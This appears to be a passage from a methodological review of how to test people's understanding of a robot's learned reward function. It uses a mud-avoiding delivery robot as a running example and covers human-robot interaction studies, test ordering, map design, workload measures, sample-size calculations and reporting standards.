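| Before the lessons | 0, 1, 3, 7 | 2.75 | 6 muddy steps |
| After the open map | 3, 7 | 5 | 10 dry steps |
| After the fenced map | 3 | 3 | 6 muddy steps |

The first lesson is correct, but it temporarily makes the robot choose the wrong route when the fence is up. Someone who answers "about 3" every time is nearly right before the lessons, wrong after the first and right after the second, without learning anything. To score such answers, a researcher has to save the robot's estimate at each question.

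The robot's estimate includes its uncertainty as well as the average. Before the lessons, the robot already takes the right route on both maps, although it hasn't ruled out that mud carries no penalty. The average of the remaining weights can point in exactly the right direction while the robot is still very uncertain, so Mirenzi and Admoni measure a robot's learning by scoring every set of weights that is still possible and averaging the scores. A test of people's understanding should likewise cover both what penalty the robot is using and how certain its estimate is.

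### Three comparisons

Suppose that after the first lesson, the manager assumes the robot now uses a penalty of 3. A researcher could compare:

- her belief with the robot's estimate (3 against 5), which measures her understanding
- the robot's estimate with her goal (5 against 3), which measures the robot's learning
- her next lesson with what the robot lacks, which measures her teaching

The robot can't yet tell whether the penalty is 3 or 7. If she shows it another dry detour on the open map, it learns nothing, because both penalties lead to that route. A lesson on the fenced map would show it which penalty is correct.

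Her understanding should be scored against the robot's current estimate of her reward function, but it is easy to use her actual reward function by mistake. Suppose the researcher asks which route the robot would take with the fence up, and she draws the muddy one. Under the robot's current estimate, that route earns 9 points and the dry detour earns 10, so her regret should be 1, not the 0 it would be under her actual reward function.

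The mistake of assuming that the robot already shares its teacher's goal becomes harder to detect as the teaching succeeds. Once the robot has learned that goal, anyone who makes this assumption will get a perfect score, so testing people is most useful while the robot's goal still differs from the teacher's. Researchers can calculate what the assumption would score after each lesson and use it as a baseline.

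The robot must also not learn from the test. If the manager correctly predicts the ten-step detour and the robot treats her drawing as a lesson, it would rule out a penalty of 3, which is the one she wants, and keep 7.

### Asking what the robot has learned

In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) studied a robot that learns by showing people two trajectories and asking which they prefer. People can also learn about the robot from these questions. If both trajectories stack the dishes but carry them at different heights, the robot appears to know about stacking and be unsure about height. A question chosen only for its information gain can mislead people, because one trajectory might fail to stack the dishes even though the robot has already learned to.

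Their model of how people interpret a question *Q* is:

P(*Q* | *z*) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − *z*‖²)

Here μ and σ are the average and spread of the features in the trajectories shown, and *z* contains the same two values for the behaviour the robot has learned so far. In other words, people expect the robot's questions to resemble what it would do.

In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot arm ask questions that this model chose to be as revealing as possible. The arm was learning how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. After every three questions, people rated from 1 to 5 how well it had learned each preference. They gave lower ratings to the preferences it was unsure about (p < 0.001), whether that was height alone or both height and distance from the ball. The survey did not compare these questions with ordinary ones.

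Habibian and colleagues later did make that comparison with a real robot, though with only 10 participants. The participants taught the robot to sort cups onto shelves, but the researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. When the robot's 12 questions were chosen only to gain information, participants were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences, including the two it had learned. When the questions were also chosen to reveal its progress, participants correctly recognised that it had learned everything except which cup to pick up. Blocking one feature is useful because people who assume that the teaching worked will get that feature wrong.

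These ratings show whether people know what the robot is sure about, but not whether they know what it has concluded. The yard manager could correctly say that the robot is still unsure about the mud penalty without knowing whether its current estimate is too high or too low.

Habibian and colleagues also let the same 10 people decide when a dish-stacking robot was ready to work on its own. The robot's regret usually fell below the study's threshold after two to four questions. People deployed it after about six when its questions revealed its progress. When the robot chose questions only to gain information, people answered all 12 and never chose to deploy it. The timing of deployment is a decision that matters in practice, but someone who stops the questions late may just be cautious.

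In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), 30 participants taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. They earned an extra dollar if they stopped as soon as the learner knew the rule. This bonus shrank with each unnecessary card, so participants lost money if they kept teaching just to be safe. The researchers counted the unnecessary cards and the attempts to end the session, which let them detect both stopping too late and trying to stop too early. The learner had to learn a rule instead of a reward function, but the same measures would work for either.

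People can also say what they are trying to teach. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle. People described their intention for each round in their own words, a language model matched it to a list of concepts, and a program compared those concepts with what the robot learned:

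mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned ÷ concepts learned)

This is close to a free response test with a new correct answer each round. However, it tests whether people can predict how a lesson will affect the robot, not whether they know everything the robot has learned. People who received feedback based on the score taught better than people who received feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback.

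The formula doesn't penalise people for listing concepts the robot hasn't learned, so someone who lists every concept gets a perfect score of 0 whenever the robot learns anything. In one of the paper's examples, a person means to teach colours and shapes, but the robot learns only colours. The formula gives a mismatch of 0, but the paper gives 0.5, which is the value you would get by dividing by the number of intended concepts.

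### When another teacher has been at work

Mirenzi and Admoni's theory can be used to measure how outdated a teacher's picture of the robot is. Suppose a colleague gives the open-map lesson while the yard manager is away. The manager still thinks four mud penalties are possible, but only two are, so her picture is log₂(4/2) = 1 bit behind. If she repeats the lesson, she expects it to halve the possibilities, but the robot learns nothing. If the robot first tells her that it already prefers the dry route on the open map, she catches up without wasting a lesson.

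In their simulations, four teachers took turns. When the teachers always knew what the robot had learned, it needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to reach a set level of alignment with the true reward. That rose to about 1.1 when each teacher knew only their own lessons, and to about 0.95 when the robot also made statements chosen to correct their beliefs about what it had learned. These teachers always chose the best lesson given their beliefs, so the simulations show how much outdated beliefs slow down a very good teacher.

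In their study with people, the robot had to learn where a fork, a knife and a cup belonged on a simulated table. Participants could see the correct arrangement. Each taught eight rounds under each condition, taking turns with a hidden, simulated co-teacher. In two conditions, the robot opened each round with a statement about what it had learned, and participants had to restate it by completing the sentence "The robot believes ..." or answer "not sure". In every condition, participants also rated after each turn how much the robot had learned about each object's location.

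These answers could have tested understanding directly. A researcher could score the restatements against the robot's statements and compare the ratings for each object with how uncertain the robot still was about it. But Mirenzi and Admoni report no results for either, only how well the robot learned.

How much participants' own rounds reduced the robot's regret is a better proxy for their understanding than the robot's final alignment, because half of the lessons came from a co-teacher who always knew exactly what the robot had learned. Participants' rounds reduced regret more with corrective statements than with no statements (a standardised effect of 0.24, p = 0.038), but not significantly more than with plain summaries of the robot's estimate (0.07, p = 0.476). The study therefore gives little reason to think that corrective statements helped people understand the robot better than summaries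 did.

### Reward recovery as an indirect measure

Researchers also judge people's understanding by how much their teaching improves the robot's reward function, a measure called *reward recovery*. Merker and colleagues used it when 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. Everyone knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from people. Earlier demonstrations had taught the robot too little about one of these goals. Before people gave three new demonstrations, the robot either asked for help without giving any guidance, showed how it would currently move, or named the feature it was unsure about.

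Adding the new demonstrations raised the true reward of the robot's chosen trajectories by 0.021 when the robot had named the feature, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. It lowered the reward by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot move.

Much of this difference came from how the learning algorithm used the demonstrations. After the robot named a feature, the algorithm assumed that people had paid close attention to that feature and little to the others. When it instead assumed equal care about every feature, the same demonstrations produced a loss of 0.017 rather than an improvement of 0.021. When it made the first assumption in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183), though they still favoured naming the feature. Reward recovery therefore partly reflected the algorithm's assumptions about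 the demonstrations rather than people's understanding of the robot.

People's own accounts are more direct evidence. Each person did two tasks per condition, which gives 24 cases for each:

| Before demonstrating | Emphasised only the missing feature | Emphasised it along with others | Emphasised only others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Watched the robot | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Heard the feature named | 12 | 11 | 1 |

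After watching the robot, people missed the feature it lacked in 9 of 24 cases. This fits the point in Habibian and others' review that watching a robot's behaviour shows only parts of what it has learned. People who had no guidance did better by trying to cover everything. People also did well after the robot named the feature, but this is weak evidence of understanding because they could repeat what they had just heard.

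Participants also disagreed on what the robot needed to know. They knew which feature it was unsure about, but not what it had got wrong. Merker and colleagues explain that some people who heard that the robot was uncertain about its distance to the laptop moved the arm closer than before to show it a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as they could. The average distance barely changed (0.380, compared with 0.378 without guidance), but the spread between people more than doubled.

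Participants also became less consistent on the features that the robot didn't name. When the robot asked about people, for example, the spread in distances to the laptop was more than three times as large as without guidance. The researchers had told participants to focus on just what the robot didn't understand, so the wider spread doesn't show that they had forgotten the laptop.

Better teaching is still some evidence of better understanding, because people who know what a robot hasn't learned can choose lessons that teach it. But if the delivery robot says "I'm unsure about mud", the yard manager can give it a perfect lesson about mud without knowing whether it has learned the step cost. She could also understand its estimate exactly and still teach badly because she is clumsy with the controls. Comparing people who heard the same explanation would help. If those who know more about the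 rest of the robot's reward function teach it better, their better teaching probably doesn't come only from following instructions.

Self-ratings can't fill this gap. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people answer a robot's preference queries and rate whether they understood what the robot was trying to learn from each one. Ratings were higher when the robot named the feature it was unsure about (p = 0.026). In half of the conditions, the robot chose queries more relevant to what it didn't know, but this didn't significantly change the ratings (p = 0.382). People may have been rating what the robot told them more than what they could work out from its queries. One person who was told the feature still wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" it over the others, and a test of reward understanding should measure whether people understand that trade-off.

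### The effects of repeated testing

There is little reason to interrupt a session to test people, as SAGAT does with pilots, if the robot's reward function is fixed. There is much more reason to do so while the robot is learning, because one lesson can change the reward function and make a previously correct answer wrong. But frequent tests can change what people know and how they teach.

A researcher's questions can reveal what the robot has yet to learn. If a researcher asks only about mud, the manager may reasonably conclude that mud is the problem and teach the robot about it next. Habibian and colleagues' participants drew this kind of conclusion from the robot's questions, and they could do the same with a researcher's. Asking about every feature each time, in the same words, mostly prevents this. Mirenzi and Admoni did so by asking about all three objects after every turn.

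Answering questions can also teach people something, even without feedback. In Mirenzi and Admoni's study, participants had to write down what the robot believed only in the two conditions with statements. They may have taught better in those conditions than in the one without statements partly because they had to stop and think about the robot's beliefs. Feedback on the answers has a larger effect, and Richter and colleagues intended their score to help people learn in this way. Once people use a score to improve, it is no longer an independent test of what they would have understood without it.

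Frequent questions are tiring too. Each of Mirenzi and Admoni's participants restated 16 statements on top of their regular ratings, and the researchers excluded five of the 106 people who finished for taking more than 100 minutes. Callaghan and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after every piece of feedback. A tired person may repeat their last answer. If the robot's estimate has changed since then, that person looks the same as someone who didn't notice what the robot learned.

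Researchers can reduce these problems by testing different people after different lessons, and leaving some untested until the end to see whether the tests changed how people taught. If researchers have time for only one test, they should run it when the robot's estimate is far from the person's goal. For the delivery robot, that moment is just after the open-map lesson, when the manager wants a penalty of 3 and the robot is using 5.

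## Designing and reporting a study

Researchers have not yet agreed on a protocol for testing people's understanding of a reward function. Experiments support some design choices. For others, such as the order of the tests, there are good reasons but no direct evidence.

### What the person must be able to do

It is best to identify the job before choosing a test, because the choice of test can change the result. A list of weights did best in the 2022 experiments, which used all four tests, and worst in Lee's, which scored only predicted routes. The pairings of jobs and tests below are advice based on reasoning, since nobody has yet compared test scores with performance in these jobs.

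| Purpose | Main test | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the robot | Feature selection, scored against the robot's current estimate | Free response |
| Predicting what it will do | Demonstration, on maps like the person's workplace | Preference, if the person only has to recognise likely routes |
| Approving it for use somewhere new | Preference, on rare and costly situations | Free response, including what the robot ignores |
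| Comparing explanations | All four | Workload |

The 2021 scores barely measure whether people know what a reward function leaves out, though they need to know this when deciding whether to approve a robot's use. For example, a supervisor deciding whether to send the delivery robot to a crowded yard has to know that its reward function has no feature for people. But someone who writes "it takes no notice of people" in a free response test gets no credit, because the formula counts only features the robot has. The researcher can ask about this directly, "What might matter in this yard that the robot takes no account of?"

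### Fixing the ground truth

Before writing any questions, the researcher should record the reward function, the limit on trip length and what the robot does when two routes tie. If the robot is still learning, the software also has to save the robot's estimate at every question.

It also helps to check that the robot actually maximises its reward. Suppose the delivery robot's planner sometimes runs out of time on the fenced map and takes the ten-step detour. People who watched the robot will predict the detour and have a regret of 1, while people who read the weights will draw the muddy route and have no regret. The sheet of weights would then look like the better explanation because of a fault in the planner. The researcher can leave such cases out of the examples, or ask participants what the robot will actually do and score their answers against its behaviour.

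### The order of the tests

Free response should come before the feature list, or people can copy their answers from the list. The same reasoning gives an order for the other tests:

1. Free response
2. Demonstration
3. Preference
4. Feature selection

The demonstration task comes before the preference task because preference queries show finished routes, including detours that a participant might not have thought of. The list of features goes last because reading "mud" could remind a participant to avoid it when drawing a route.

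With this order, people have seen many maps by the time they reach the list. If mud is the only obstacle on those maps, people can guess that it matters, so the maps should also show the decoys, such as gravel or people standing nearby. To find out how much the earlier tests affect answers to the list, a researcher could give it to a random half of the participants straight after the free response question.

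### Maps that separate misunderstandings

In Lee's studies, the share of people who found the best route fell from nearly nine in ten on easy maps to about four in ten on hard ones, which is good evidence that the choice of maps matters. But a wrong route on a hard map doesn't necessarily show what someone has misunderstood. To find that out, the researcher should list the likely mistakes, preferably from a pilot study, and work out which route each mistake would lead someone to choose.

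In the table, the robot can go straight through one muddy patch or take a longer dry route. One of the mistaken beliefs is that the robot loses 3 points for crossing a patch, however many squares the patch covers.

| Muddy squares | Extra dry steps | Robot | "It ignores mud" | "It always avoids mud" | "A square costs 1.5" | "A patch costs 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Dry | Muddy | Dry | Muddy | Dry |
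| 1 | 4 | Muddy | Muddy | Dry | Muddy | Muddy |
| 3 | 8 | Dry | Muddy | Dry | Muddy | Muddy |
| 3 | 4 | Dry | Muddy | Dry | Dry | Muddy |

Each belief gives a different column. The first two maps alone couldn't distinguish the robot's rule from the belief about patches. One careless answer can still make a person seem to hold a different belief, so each trade-off should appear at least twice, on maps that look different.

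People don't draw routes at random, so the baseline for the demonstration test has to come from a group that receives no explanation. Without such a group, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* couldn't have shown whether any of its explanations was better than no explanation.

### Measuring workload

In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they did, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also pick which of each pair contributed more to their workload, and these choices set the weights for an overall score. Many researchers skip this step and average the ratings, so researchers should report which version they used.

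The timing of the questions affects what the ratings mean. Sanneman and colleagues asked the six questions alongside two tests of understanding, so people may have been rating the tests as well as the explanation. To measure the effort of learning, the researcher should ask the questions right after the explanation. At that point, the question about performance is another self-rating of understanding, which is a reason to also report the six ratings separately.

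The task itself also adds to the workload score. The fitted lines in the same study predict a workload of about 80 in the grid survey and about 156 in the colour survey for the simplest possible map, a single region that told people almost nothing. Most of that difference can't be due to the explanation, so workload scores are most useful for comparing explanations of the same task.

Someone who skims an explanation may find it effortless, so a low effort score isn't necessarily good. If the job involves watching other robots, the researcher can also give people a second task and count what they miss.

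### Four kinds of complexity

Sanneman and Shah named four ways one setting can be more complex than another. The examples here apply them to the delivery robot.

| Kind | Simple version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Three features | Ten features |
| Individual features | Muddy squares | A ground-stability score computed from sensor readings |
| Environment | A grid of 25 squares | An open yard where the robot can steer in any direction |
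| Situation | Watching one robot | Watching it while directing a forklift |

Environment complexity also includes whether what happens next depends only on the current state or also on earlier events. Sanneman and Shah expected more complexity to favour showing behaviour over explaining features. But they expected competing tasks to reduce understanding without changing which method worked better.

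An easy grid world is at the simple end of all four, so a result from it is weak evidence about any of the others. Even among grid worlds, people found Lee's skateboard game, with 24 squares, much harder than the delivery game, with 10, though each had three features. In the earlier studies, how well a person did in one game did not reliably predict how well they did in another. Lee also cites work by Qian and Unhelkar in which people struggled most with a navigation task that had 400 possible states, while the other tasks had 3,200 and 80,000. Some of the robot's movements in the navigation task were unintuitive.

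Lee suggests considering how familiar the task is, how much the features interact and how fine the trade-offs are. Sanneman later varied the number of robots sharing the work, which isn't one of the original four kinds, and people rated scenarios with more robots more favourably.

If a study uses two settings, they should differ in only one kind of complexity. Otherwise, if a different explanation works better in the second setting, researchers won't know why. If the study includes a free response test, researchers should also recruit new people for the second setting, because anyone who has completed the first feature list knows what sort of answer is wanted.

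### A worked design

Suppose the yard's owner wants to know whether new supervisors learn more from the sheet of weights or from a set of example routes. The researcher randomly assigns people to get the sheet, the routes or, as a baseline, neither. Nobody sees both explanations, because what people learned from the first would affect their results with the second.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Practice | Two maps for a different robot, with its weights on the screen |
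| Explanation | The sheet or the example routes |
| Workload | The six NASA-TLX questions (skipped by the baseline group) |
| Free response | One open question, then "Anything else?", a ranking question and the question about what the robot ignores |
| Demonstration | Eight new maps, two for each trade-off in the table of misunderstandings |
| Preference | Eight queries with four plausible routes each |
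| Feature selection | Three real features and three decoys, with weights |

The practice maps make it less likely that people with the sheet do worse just because they lack practice, as may have happened in Lee's study. If supervisors will have the sheet beside them at work, it should stay on the screen during the tests, and the other group should be able to look back at its routes.

Eight preference queries shouldn't be too many, since Merker and colleagues gave people ten for each of two tasks. The grid survey by Sanneman and colleagues, which included two of the tests twice, took 19.5 minutes on average, so this session might take 30 to 40 minutes. A pilot would show whether that estimate is realistic, and whether any map is so easy or so hard that everyone gets the same score.

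The number of participants depends on how large a difference the study needs to detect. For two groups, it is roughly:

people per group = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. *z*₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false positive, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. *z*₂ depends on the chance of detecting a real difference, called *power*, and is 0.84 for 80%. With *d* = 0.5, the formula gives 63. An exact calculation gives 64, and *MOFU* (2025), a study of a fluffy robot's movements, reached the same figure with the same assumptions.

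Lee's results can guide the choice of *d*. The averages and test statistics imply that people's average regret had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The gap between seeing only the weights and interactive teaching was about one standard deviation, which a study could detect with 17 people per group. The gap between interactive teaching and watching examples was about 0.45 standard deviations, which would take 79 people per group. But most of both gaps came from the skateboard game. In the delivery game, people who saw only the weights did almost as well as people who only watched examples, so a study of a robot that just avoids mud might find very little difference between groups.

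It is safer to start from the smallest difference that would matter to the owner. If people's average regret on these maps has a standard deviation of one step, *d* = 0.5 is a difference of half a wasted step per map. Researchers can check the standard deviation in the pilot.

The four tests raise the numbers further. The simplest way to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% is to divide it between the main scores:

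| Main scores | False-positive risk for each | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 64 |
| Two | 2.5% | 78 |
| Four | 1.25% | 91 |

This study could name two main scores in advance, demonstration regret and feature selection, because the sheet group might do better on one and the routes group on the other. It would then need 78 people in each of those groups. Showing that *both* differences exist is harder. If each had an 80% chance of being detected and the two results were independent, the chance of detecting both would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

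Some people will fail attention checks or leave answers blank. Huang and colleagues lost 16% of their participants that way, and *MOFU* fell short of its target because its recruitment platform required equal numbers in every condition. To allow for a 15% loss, the study would need to recruit 92 people for each of the two explanations. A baseline group of 40 is enough to estimate the average regret of people without an explanation to within about 0.3 steps. Allowing for the same loss, that group would require another 48 recruits, for a total of 232.

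A study can use fewer people if each person is tested on more maps. If scores on any two maps correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average score over *k* maps is *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.2, the reliability is 0.67 for eight maps and 0.80 for sixteen. Going from eight maps to sixteen reduces the number of people needed for the demonstration test from 78 to 65, but each person has to draw twice as many routes.

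A sample that is large enough for one test may be too small for another. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) simulated repeats of its own experiment with 25 participants, and only 41% of the repeats clearly supported one of its hypotheses. For one measure in a follow-up experiment, the figure was 90.3%. A null result on the free response test therefore needs a confidence interval, or readers may take the result as evidence that the explanations work equally well.

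The results should give each test's average and spread for every group of participants before any composite score. Publishing each person's answers too would let other researchers calculate their own composites and check whether the tests fall into two groups.

### Rewards without nameable features

Some robots score behaviour with a neural network that turns camera images or sensor readings into a number. Such a network has no list of features and weights, so researchers have no ground truth for grading the free response and feature selection tests. The preference and demonstration tests still work as long as the researcher can run the network on any trajectory.

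A preference test requires only the order of the scores. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a similar way to evaluate what a robot has learned about a user, which is to predict the user's choices between trajectories without knowing the true weights. They warn that the result depends on which choices the researcher includes, and this also applies to testing people. Muslimani and colleagues' coefficient also requires only an order, so it could compare a person's ranking of several routes with the network's.

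Demonstration tests are harder to score because calculating regret requires the best possible trajectory, which a planner may not find when the reward function is a complicated network. If the planner's best trajectory scores 8.1 and a participant draws one that scores 8.4, the participant's regret is −0.3. The researcher should then use the participant's trajectory as the new best and recalculate everyone's regret. Network scores may also have no natural unit, so it is better to compare regret with the baseline group's average than to rely on the raw numbers.

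One possible replacement for the feature tests is to choose concepts that people can name, such as mud and distance, and fit a linear reward on them that approximates the network's scores. Sanneman and Shah planned to fit weights to predefined concepts in this way to create simpler explanations. But the fitted reward is a good ground truth only if it approximates the network closely. If it explains 60% of the variation in the network's scores, someone who understands the network well may be marked wrong for correct answers that depend on the other 40%.

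Another approach is to change one thing in a scene and ask participants whether the robot's score goes up or down. The researcher can get the correct answer from the network, but it applies only to that scene. The network might subtract 3 points for mud on an empty path and 9 for mud on a slope, so "How much does mud matter?" would have no single answer. The researcher would need to ask about a range of scenes.

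Recent work offers only partial solutions. In Towers and colleagues' 2025 test, people had to identify an agent's goal without giving any weights, but the researchers knew the right answers because they had written the four reward functions themselves. Lee left reward functions based on neural networks to future work.

### What a shared protocol would have to fix

For two laboratories to compare scores, they would need to share more than the names of the four tests. The 2021 and 2023 demonstration formulas give the same route different scores, and a single decoy can change a feature selection score considerably. A protocol would have to fix:

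- the tasks, including maps, reward functions, controls and limits on trip length
- the items, including the exact questions, decoys and routes on offer
- the scoring code, including how it treats ties, blank answers and the worst possible reward
- the reporting, including exclusions, baseline scores and how long people could see the explanation

Sharing a working study would settle many of these details. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) describes rebuilding published studies as programs that can run the whole procedure and collect new answers from simulated participants. In tests of reward understanding, researchers could use simulated participants to find a broken question or a scoring error before paying real people, though the simulated scores wouldn't show what people understand.

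The most developed work is on reporting. *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues) proposed a standard appendix for details that papers often leave out for lack of space. *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?* (Holthaus and colleagues) turned that appendix into an 11-page web form, which nine experienced researchers tried. Seven agreed that making the form mandatory would help reviewers, and six agreed that it would help authors, but three found it somewhat too detailed. The form already covers hypotheses, instructions, timing and code. Researchers studying reward understanding would also need to report the reward function and the test maps.

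IEEE, the engineering association, lists P3108, a recommended practice for human studies in human-robot interaction, as an active project. In May 2026, its chair, Bagchi, invited comments on a draft of 65 to 70 pages and planned to submit it for publication that year (*Call for Reviewers*, 2026). The draft covers study design, measures and reporting in general, so it could support a protocol for measuring reward understanding but wouldn't replace one.

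Researchers have good reasons not to standardize everything yet. Fischer argues in *Effect Confirmed, Patient Dead* that concentrating on replication makes field studies nearly impossible, discourages a variety of methods and draws attention away from how context and culture affect people's responses to robots. In studies of reward understanding, an easy grid world could become the standard because it is easy to share. Researchers would then improve explanations for three features and 25 squares, and a list of reward weights might keep scoring best even though it fails when people have to plan further ahead. Published test items also become less useful over time, because people who take many online studies may see the same maps again.

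Reporting rules and scoring code are worth agreeing on now because they leave researchers free to choose their own tasks. Shared tasks and items could start as numbered versions that laboratories use alongside their own. This arrangement could last until several teams have run the same four tests in settings that differ in more than the number of squares.
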